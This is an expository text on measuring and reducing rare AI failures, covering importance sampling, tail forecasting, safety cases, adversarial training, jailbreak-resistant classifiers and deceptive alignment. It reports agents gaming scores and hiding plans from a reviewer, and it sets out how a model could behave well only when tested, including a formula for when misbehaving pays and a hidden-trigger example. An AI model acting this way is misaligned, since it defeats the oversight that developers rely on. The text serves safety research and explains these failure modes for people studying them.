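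### Importance sampling

A tester who already suspects what causes a failure can measure its rate with far fewer runs. Suppose that a trigger, some feature of the input, appears once in a million inputs and makes the system fail 20 per cent of the time. The tester puts the trigger into a thousand runs, sees about 200 failures, and multiplies the failure rate by the trigger's frequency:

$$\frac{200}{1000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-7},$$

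or 2 failures in 10 million inputs. If the tester had drawn inputs as they occur in deployment, it would have taken about a billion runs to meet the trigger a thousand times and see the same 200 failures.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. In general, let $p(x)$ be the probability of an input $x$ in deployment, let $q(x)$ be its probability in the test, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

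$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right].$$

The tester makes failures more common in the test, then divides the weight of each failure by how many times more likely its input is in the test than in deployment. In the example, every input with the trigger is a million times as likely in the test, so each failure counts as a millionth of a failure.

The formula holds only if $q$ gives some probability to every input on which the system could fail. The tester in the example never runs an input without the trigger, so the estimate omits failures with any other cause. If the system also failed once in a million inputs for some unrelated reason, the true rate would be 1.2 in a million, six times the estimate. Adding some ordinary inputs to the test would meet the formula's condition but would hardly help in practice, since the estimate would stay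 too low until one of those other failures turned up. The tester must also know how common the trigger is. If it is ten times as common as the tester thinks, the true rate from this cause is ten times the estimate.

Another objection to the method is that it works by making the system fail. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during evaluation. Developers usually test dangerous behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but a capable system may escape. After its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

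### Rare answers to the same question

A language model chooses each word at random from a probability distribution, so it may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this on five small open models with 313 harmful requests. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. An automated judge scored each answer, and the researchers counted answers that scored at least 0.75 out of 1 as harmful.

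Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely word at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0 per cent of them received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

False alarms matter here too. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a "harmful" answer to 63 per cent of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's figure was much lower, which suggests that the judge usually made fewer false alarms than this, at least on Olmo's answers.

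Generating ten thousand answers to every request takes too much computation for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the answers instead of the inputs. They used a technique called steering to build an unsafe version of each model. They averaged the model's internal activity over a set of harmful examples and over a set of harmless ones, then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activity while it wrote. The unsafe version often produces harmful answers, and they weight each one by $p/q$, where $p$ is the probability that the original model would write that answer and $q$ is the probability that the unsafe version would.

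This works badly if the unsafe version writes answers that the original would almost never give. The researchers therefore made the two more similar, either by mixing their word probabilities or by letting the original model take over after the first few tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then applied them to all the requests. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, they could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

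Much smaller probabilities are harder to check. The researchers compared their estimates with 10,000 plain samples, which would usually contain no example of a one-in-a-million answer. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be wrong for another.

### Forecasting from near misses

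A clean test contains more information than the absence of failures, because some queries may have come closer to causing one than others. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that at least one of $n$ queries produces the behaviour is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

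The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be large even if no single query is very likely to cause one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. Usually, though, a few queries account for much of the risk, and Jones and colleagues try to forecast the highest probability of failure among them.

Their forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line once the score is high enough:

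$$\log \Pr(\psi > s) \approx as+b, \qquad a<0.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the worst to expect among $n$ queries. If we set the share above the line's score to $1/n$ and convert back to probabilities, we get a power law in the number of queries,

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

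where $C = e^{b/a}$ and $k=-1/a$.

Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in a thousand has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the power law, it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The forecast probability for the worst query in 100,000 is therefore about one in 60, although no query in the evaluation of a thousand had a probability above one in 10,000.

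To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely each of four models was to answer with a particular sentence of harmful instructions. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and the versions of both before safety training. They then split the queries into small evaluation sets and large simulated deployments. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

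Over the full range of sizes tested, 72 per cent of forecasts came that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence.

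Calculating the probability of one exact sentence takes little computation, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecast was right 75 per cent of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more often than not. The researchers also tested the method on harmful choices by the model itself, using 100,000 sets of developer's instructions and multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, though a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does as an agent.

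These simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would require running that many. They also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

Schwarzer and Niekum describe two ways the forecast can fail. The tail may not be straight, in which case the extended line diverges from the true values. Deployment may also contain a rare, dangerous kind of input that the evaluation set lacks. The line then describes only the other inputs, and the forecast can be much too low. They tested eleven language models on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

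A better formula cannot make forecasts of rare failures accurate if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large pool of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They use the model's scores on the first set to forecast its results on the second, then adjust its weights to reduce the error. Training could also reduce the error by making the model more dangerous, so they let each input's score change the weights only in the direction that lowers the risk on that input.

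One experiment used a language model that had been told never to reveal a password. The training cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60, while training the model simply to be safer cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both methods lowered the worst-case risk by about the same amount. In a simple grid world where an agent had to avoid rare traps, the training cut the error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for higher reward did about as well.

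The pool must contain some inputs of the rare kind, because otherwise no split would reveal that the forecast was wrong. The method might help a good deal when a developer knows that such inputs exist but can't include them all in every evaluation. It helps much less with a trigger that nobody has thought of.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Engineers who estimate the chance that a structure will fail have a method that needs neither a known trigger nor an extended line. Instead of waiting for a rare event, they break it into a series of less rare ones. Let $F_1$ be the event that an input comes fairly close to causing a failure, $F_2$ that it comes closer still, and so on up to the failure itself, $F_L$. Each event includes the next, so

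$$P(F_L) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_L \mid F_{L-1}).$$

The tester draws, say, 20,000 ordinary inputs and keeps the 10 per cent that came closest to failure. The tester then makes small random changes to these to produce 20,000 new inputs that are at least as close, and again keeps the closest 10 per cent. Five such stages reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000 and take about 100,000 runs in total. Plain sampling needs about $100/P$ runs to estimate a probability $P$ to within roughly 10 per cent, which is ten million here.

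It is hard to measure how close an input came to causing a failure. An engineer can compare the load on a beam with the load at which it breaks, but there is no obvious equivalent for a chatbot that refused a request. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) derive a measure from inputs already labelled as failures or as normal. They use a neural network to turn each input into a list of numbers, then score new inputs by how close they lie to the failures.

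For misread handwritten digits, where plain sampling could measure the true failure rate, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with the traditional method. The researchers also estimated how often jailbreaks would occur in a simulated population of mostly harmless users, using the internal activity of a model that screens conversations for unsafe content. When at least one user in a thousand was an attacker, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6 per cent on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28 per cent, so the true error could be considerably larger.

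Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds even if the tester stops the cascade early, provided that the estimate at each stage is not too high on average. The guarantee limits how far the estimate can exceed the true probability. For example, the estimate has at most a 5 per cent chance of being more than 20 times too high. But there is no limit on how far the estimate can fall short, which is the error that matters more to a developer worried about catastrophes. The method is also limited by its need for labelled failures, since a new kind of failure may look nothing like the old ones.

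### How low is low enough?

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often people will use the system. If it fails with a small probability $p$ on each use, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ uses is at most $Np$. A developer who will accept a 1 per cent chance of any catastrophe in a billion uses therefore needs a failure rate below one in 100 billion. Testing alone could establish that only after 300 billion runs without a failure.

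In practice, the developer has to combine test results with other evidence. Suppose tests indicate that a system attempts harm in at most 3 of every 10,000 runs, and a monitor stops 99.9 per cent of such attempts. Then at most 3 in 10 million runs would include a successful attempt. This estimate holds only if the monitor works equally well on the attempts that occur in deployment, and the monitor may well miss an attempt unusual enough for the tests to have missed.

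Safety-critical industries set out such reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI systems should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It uses "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

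On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

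The documentation should cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Among other things, developers should track whether models recognise that they are in a test, set thresholds that block further progress, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

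Neither article mentions a maximum failure rate. That may be sensible, since a developer could not verify a rate of one in 100 billion by any of the methods above. But without a maximum, the decision rests on the reviewers' judgement.

By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to outside users. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims that Apollo Research, an outside assessor, will examine at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The $3/n$ bound applies to this claim because it describes a record with no failures. A million independent tasks without a known attempt would still be consistent with a rate of 3 in a million, or 6 in a million if the monitors catch only half of all attempts. Another claim is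 that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) do not elicit subversion. To test this, the assessors have to search for failures, because a random sample would seldom contain any.

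## Searching for failures and training on them

A developer can also train the system on the failures a search finds. Christiano describes this as a game in which the system, A, takes turns with an adversary, B, which plays the part of the environment. For example, B writes the user's messages if A is a chatbot, or decides what other road users do if A drives a car. The judge then reads the transcript, and B wins if it is catastrophic.

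The game stands in for the search of every possible environment in the hardening procedure. Before each real episode, it runs as follows:

1. A and B play, and the judge rules on the transcript.
2. If the transcript is catastrophic, it goes into A's training data with a reward of −1 and into B's with a reward of +1. The count of games B has lost returns to zero.
3. If it is harmless, it goes into B's training data with a reward of −1, and the count rises by one.
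4. When B has lost N games in a row, the real episode begins.

B learns from every game, so it should get better at finding the remaining failures. The judge has to reject implausible situations, because otherwise B could win by inventing emergencies that no system could handle.

The developer chooses N. By the $3/n$ bound, 300 straight losses are good evidence that B wins less than about 1 per cent of games. This bounds the adversary's success rate, not A's failure rate in deployment. B may be losing because A has no failures left, or because B is bad at finding them. Christiano hoped for a B so good that if it couldn't produce a catastrophe, the real environment couldn't either, but he saw serious problems with the approach and did not think it could work on its own.

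### The min-max objective

Let $c_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a system with weights $\theta$ does something catastrophic in situation $x$. The adversary looks for the situation that makes this probability as high as possible, and training looks for the weights that make the adversary's best result as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_{x \in X} c_\theta(x).$$

As in the hardening procedure, how rarely $x$ occurs in deployment does not matter as long as $x$ is in $X$, the set of situations the adversary can produce.

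A system that refuses every request would score perfectly, so the developer has to measure usefulness as well. One way is to add the ordinary training error and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell_\theta(x)] + \lambda \max_{x\in X} c_\theta(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for safety.

Most research on adversarial training concerns a narrower problem in image recognition. The adversary starts from an ordinary picture $x$ with the correct label $y$ and may add only a tiny change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

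$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

A picture of a panda still shows a panda after a change this small, so the correct answer is still $y$ and nobody has to judge the result. But the inputs that cause catastrophes may not resemble ordinary inputs with small changes. If the adversary can write anything, someone has to decide whether each result is a failure.

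### Choosing the adversary

If the developer has the network's weights, the adversary can use them to find failures. Training uses calculus to work out how to change each weight to reduce the error, and the same method shows how to change each number in the input to increase the error most. The adversary can follow this gradient directly in an image, where each pixel can become slightly brighter or darker. This works less well on text, because "knife" can't change gradually into "spoon", and the adversary can use the gradient only as a guide to which words to replace.

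People can attack a system even when they see only its answers. They understand what would count as a catastrophe, but they are slow and expensive, and they tend to repeat a trick that has worked. A language model can write thousands of attacks cheaply, but it tends to produce some kinds more than others, and someone or something still has to judge them.

The developer must also decide how to add the failures to the training data. A system trained only on failures may forget its ordinary task, so developers usually mix them with ordinary examples. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice too. Its target models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model writes difficult examples, and a program keeps those that the target gets wrong. The program groups these by kind of mistake, such as errors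 over negation, and learns which kinds are most useful to train on. It rates a kind of mistake higher if training on it improves the target's accuracy on separate test data, and lower if the target forgets what it knew or needs a lot of extra data.

The method raised the accuracy of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, from 54.67 to 71.99 per cent on one benchmark and from 88.48 to 92.60 per cent on another. These are averages, so they reflect common errors. The way the program checks its examples would be a problem for rare errors, because three judge models must all agree with an example's intended label before it enters the training data. This keeps out bad labels, but it also discards any example that both the target model and at least one judge get wrong.

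### Why more search finds few new failures

Christiano's 2018 post gives a thought experiment about the limits of search. Suppose it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure. The first takes two seconds and the tenth about 17 minutes. Finding the first $N$ takes

$$2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^N = 2^{N+1} - 2$$

seconds in total. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so one day of search finds 15 failures and runs out of time on the sixteenth. A thousand days of search finds 25.

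The developer has done a thousand times as much work to find ten more failures. If use of the released system then amounts to a million days of search, users will find 35 failures, including ten that the developer never saw. Ordinary users are not looking for failures and may find them much more slowly than an adversary would, but there are a great many users, and some are attackers.

The numbers are invented, but software testers have seen a similar pattern. Fuzzers look for security holes by running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs. In experiments, each additional vulnerability took exponentially more machines to find, although extra machines found the same vulnerabilities proportionally faster. A developer with a larger budget may therefore find the easy failures sooner without finding many more of the hard ones.

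The thought experiment treats each failure as separate. If training on the first 15 also removed the next 20, the developer would not need to find those 20. The number of failures the developer must find therefore depends on how far each correction generalises, which only experiments can settle. Even if the search caught every failure, it would be hard to know that it had. A commenter on the post thought that an adversary with enough help might meet Christiano's standard, but saw no way to argue strongly that it had.

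### Making the adversary's job easier

Christiano suggests several ways to help the adversary. One is for the developer to build a stronger adversary, such as a team of people and AI systems that together are more capable than the system under attack, while keeping the adversary's task the same.

Other suggestions change the adversary's task. Tools that read the network's internal activity could direct the adversary to likely failures. They could also let it win without causing a catastrophe, if it makes the system reason in a way that looks likely to cause one in other circumstances. Or the adversary could change some of the network's internal activity directly, an idea that researchers later developed as latent adversarial training. It should have enough control to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but not so much that it could make any system fail. Formal verification methods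 could similarly help guide the search and widen the range of attacks.

The developer could also change what the system observes. An hour of realistic video from a busy street is hard to fake. If the system received only a short written description of the street, an adversary could fake that easily, and testers could try far more situations, but the system would lose whatever the description leaves out.

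A good adversary does not guarantee that training will settle down. Suppose that the system controls one number, $\theta$, and the adversary another, $x$, and that the system's loss is $\theta x$. The solution is for both to be zero. If both sides take a small step of size $\eta$ at the same time, each in the direction that helps it most, $\theta$ becomes $\theta - \eta x$ and $x$ becomes $x + \eta\theta$. Then

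$$(\theta-\eta x)^2 + (x+\eta\theta)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(\theta^2+x^2),$$

so each step takes them further from the solution, and they circle it for ever in a widening spiral. A real system might do something like this if it learned to resist one attack, then lost that resistance while learning to resist the next. Christiano's game has some protection, because every past failure stays in the training data. He thought slow or failed convergence was an important research problem but less likely to be fatal than an adversary that misses things.

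### Learning from weaker agents

The adversary in Christiano's game is also hard to train, because it learns from its wins and hardly ever wins against a good system. A thousand losses give it very little information about where to look for failures.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gets around this by using agents that are less robust than the one under test. These agents fail more often, which provides more failures to learn from, and the developer can reuse data from the final agent's own training. The method learns which situations cause the weaker agents to fail, then concentrates the final agent's tests on those situations. Like importance sampling, it still gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

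In tests on a simulated humanoid body and in a driving simulator, this method found catastrophic failures and estimated their frequency several orders of magnitude faster than random testing, taking minutes to hours instead of days.

This works if weaker and stronger agents fail in similar situations. They probably do when the failure is falling over or driving off the road, but this is less likely for malign failures, since a weak agent may be unable to do the harmful thing at all. For example, testing an agent that can't write working malware won't show when a more capable agent would release malware.

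### Redwood's injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues tried adversarial training on language in 2022, in a project Christiano had proposed. Ziegler explained on AXRP that he divides the alignment problem into giving a system good training signals and preventing catastrophes. His team wanted to study only the second part, so they chose a "catastrophe" that anybody could recognise. Their system read three sentences of a story and had to add one more without causing any character a physical injury.

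A language model trained on fan fiction proposed sentences. A smaller network, the classifier, scored how likely each one was to describe an injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a threshold. If the classifier let through a sentence describing an injury, that counted as a catastrophe.

A lower threshold stops more injuries but also discards more harmless sentences. The researchers lowered it as far as they could without readers preferring the unfiltered stories by more than a small margin. They settled on a threshold between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so the system rejected any sentence that the classifier scored above about 0.2 per cent. At this threshold the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Readers still chose the filtered sentence about 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality. Rejecting harmless sentences did little damage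 to quality because a story can almost always continue in some other way, but it would do much more in a task with only one right answer.

The classifier first trained on 166,210 labelled examples, about 10 per cent of them injurious. Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors wrote examples by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit an example if it scored below 5 per cent and they believed it was injurious. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and offered replacements that would lower it. The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples respectively.

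The researchers then measured how long contractors took, on average, to find one failure:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training roughly doubled the time, though the 44-minute figure is uncertain (the 95 per cent interval runs from 31 to 67). The corrections also generalised to some extent, since the final classifier resisted most of the attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of its remaining failures were old ones that nobody had found.

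Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In a test of 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 were injurious, every version of the classifier missed only two or three of the injurious ones. Even without adversarial training, the low threshold caught nearly all of them. The team would have had to label about 30,000 random examples, at a cost of about $10,000, to find one failure. With the tool, a contractor could find one in the original classifier for about $8.

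The team later wrote that it had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and that its first announcement had been too positive. One researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a continuation that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The final classifier scored it 0.10 per cent, low enough to pass. The classifier had not even learned the adversarial examples in its own training data very well. With the threshold at 50 per cent, it passed more than 99 per cent of similar examples from the last round, most of them injurious.

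The team had several explanations. The contractors had to make the score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had died earlier. The classifier therefore saw few of the blatant failures that the team most wanted to prevent. The team also retrained it only once during the last round, so contractors could reuse the same few tricks. Finally, the team suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks, which would make the same contractors' work harder without making the system much safer against anyone else.

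The task was a poor model of the catastrophes that worry alignment researchers. The classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand that a sentence described an injury, and a larger network would probably have done better without any advance in method. The team thought it should have trained the story-writer rather than a classifier, and counted only vivid descriptions of injury as failures. A weak model would then hardly ever fail, and a model skilled enough to write such a description should also be able to learn to avoid writing one.

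One reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. Ten more doublings would turn 26 minutes into about 440 hours, but the project gives no reason to expect each to be as easy as the first. As the team pointed out, the project also doesn't show that adversarial training can't work, because the team's own choices could explain the weak results. But it is decent evidence that robustness is hard to achieve.

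### Filters trained on generated attacks

Redwood's team also tried to train a language model as the adversary and failed. Such adversaries are now common. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, sets up situations meant to provoke misbehaviour and talks with the target model over several turns.

In early 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers. As in Redwood's system, the classifiers are separate from the language model. They screen both the user's requests and the model's answers. The "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses this list to write many harmful and harmless examples, then rewrites them in the style of known attacks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. If the rules change, the developer can generate new examples without paying people to write them.

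People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But this version refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic tested a later version on 10,000 generated attacks, and 4.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 86 per cent without the classifiers. The later version refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. In a public trial, four participants got past all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

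In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. A check that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. According to Anthropic, this used a fortieth of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the system refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours of attempts.

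These results are much better than Redwood's, with a much smaller increase in refusals, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. They still fall far short of a worst-case guarantee. If each attack had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, a hundred attempts would have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one success. In practice, attempts are not independent, and a company can ban a user who keeps trying. The classifiers are also designed to stop users from obtaining forbidden content, so their constitution may not cover a harmful action that no user asked for.

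### Automated researchers

Language models can now also look for better ways to train away the failures that a search has found. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to do this. The agents worked one at a time on ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, in which a model abandons the truth to agree with the user.

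Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it by training a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings. The agents could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

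$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

A method that raised a score from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would get no credit, although its ordinary average would be 60 per cent. This is a little like the worst-case objective, except that the worst case is taken over a handful of benchmarks rather than over inputs. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

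On all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never optimised for. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to audits with Petri. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods developed against only one did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The comparison favoured the agents because they could test and improve their ideas, while the researchers submitted theirs once. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflated it somewhat. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working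 for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 per failure, plus the computing time for training and testing.

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, and none of the 39 was among the methods they reported. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or hid a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. The researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might be caught less often.

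In a further experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, with Petri providing the score. The researchers rejected changes that made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more likely to recognise a test. The agent tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. With the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 per cent on the audit. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

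All this requires a way to measure the failure. The agents needed a score that rose as the failure became less common, which an ordinary benchmark can't provide for a very rare one. Chen and colleagues list rare and unknown failures as the first problem for future work. They suggest training a model to forecast the next generation of systems' failures from those of earlier ones, or estimating very small probabilities accurately enough for the agents to reduce them. They also propose tools that would turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a full test, though somebody would still have to find those transcripts.

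### What search still finds

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argued that all machine learning systems of the time were vulnerable to adversarial attack, even those with superhuman skill, and that robustness might lag behind capability. Models have since become far more capable, but people who search hard enough still find failures in the strongest ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent on the Petri audit, which leaves plenty of room for misbehaviour, although the audit's situations are designed to provoke it. Testers who attacked the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found them brittle in several high-risk areas, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

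## Systems that behave well only when tested

When an adversary misses a failure because it is rare, more search will eventually help. But it may not help at all if the system can tell when it is being tested, because the system could pass every test it recognises and still cause a catastrophe in use.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls a system deceptively aligned if it is malign but pretends to be benign. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that avoids catastrophic suggestions during training but looks for chances to make them once the harm would be real.

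### How deceptive alignment could arise

The argument that training could produce such a system runs as follows:

1. Training rewards behaviour, and systems with different aims can behave in the same way.
2. Partway through training, a system acquires an aim that its developer did not intend. The aim concerns what happens after training as well as during it.
3. The system learns from its inputs what the developer rewards, and that training will change its weights if it does something else.
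4. It reasons that if it misbehaves now, training will replace its aim, but if it behaves well, it can keep the aim until deployment.
5. It therefore behaves well and earns as much reward as a system that shares the developer's aims. Training finds nothing to correct.
6. After deployment, once it concludes that nobody can correct it any more, it acts on its own aim.

Hubinger's concern in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* is that a model could learn about the true reward from its input before training has made it pursue that reward for its own sake. If training instils the intended aim first, the system has no conflicting aim to conceal. It is uncertain whether training gives systems lasting aims of their own at all, but there is much less doubt that a system could work out that it is in training, since current models often write that they are being tested.

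Adversarial training may not fix a system that behaves well only when tested. If the system recognises the adversary's situation as a test, it behaves well and training has no misbehaviour to penalise. If it mistakes the test for real use and misbehaves, training penalises it, but the system could avoid future penalties equally well by giving up the aim behind the misbehaviour or by getting better at spotting tests.

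The Alignment Research Center expects that even a deceptive system that is very good at recognising tests would sometimes mistake one for real use and produce a catastrophic plan. Because such plans are complicated, a benign system would hardly ever produce one by accident, so even a tiny rate of them would reveal the deception. But the rate could be far too low for any tester to observe.

How often it slips should depend on what it stands to lose. Suppose the system gains $G$ if it misbehaves in deployment and loses $L$ if it misbehaves in a test, and that it puts the probability of a test at $q$. Misbehaving pays only if $(1-q)G > qL$, which means

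$$q < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If a system would lose 99 times as much by misbehaving in a test as it could gain by misbehaving in deployment, it will behave well until it is more than 99 per cent sure that nobody is testing it. Realistic tests can therefore restrain the system while it remains unsure, even if they don't expose it, because it has to pass up real opportunities that look like tests.

### The factors of RSA-2048

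Christiano gives the example of a system that behaves well until somebody factors RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The system can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, which takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second, but a tester would have to find the factors to trigger the bad behaviour. A randomly guessed prime of the right length would have a chance of roughly one in $10^{305}$ of being a factor.

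The tester could know exactly what the system will do and still be unable to produce that behaviour in a test. A billion clean runs would give no evidence about how the system responds to the trigger, because none of them could have contained it. If somebody then factored the number and published the result, every copy of the system that read the news would start behaving harmfully at about the same time.

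Christiano called the example silly, and nobody expects training to produce this particular rule. The example still matters because recognising a situation can be much easier than constructing it, even when no cryptography is involved. A system might behave well until years of consistent news from many sources showed that people could no longer shut it down. Testers would find it very hard to fake that much evidence. Christiano proposed pseudo-inputs for situations like these, which testers can describe but not construct.

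Reading the rule from the network's weights could also fail. A network could spread the check across many neurons in a form nobody recognises, and determining whether two circuits compute the same function in general takes a lot of computation.

### What theorists have proved about backdoors

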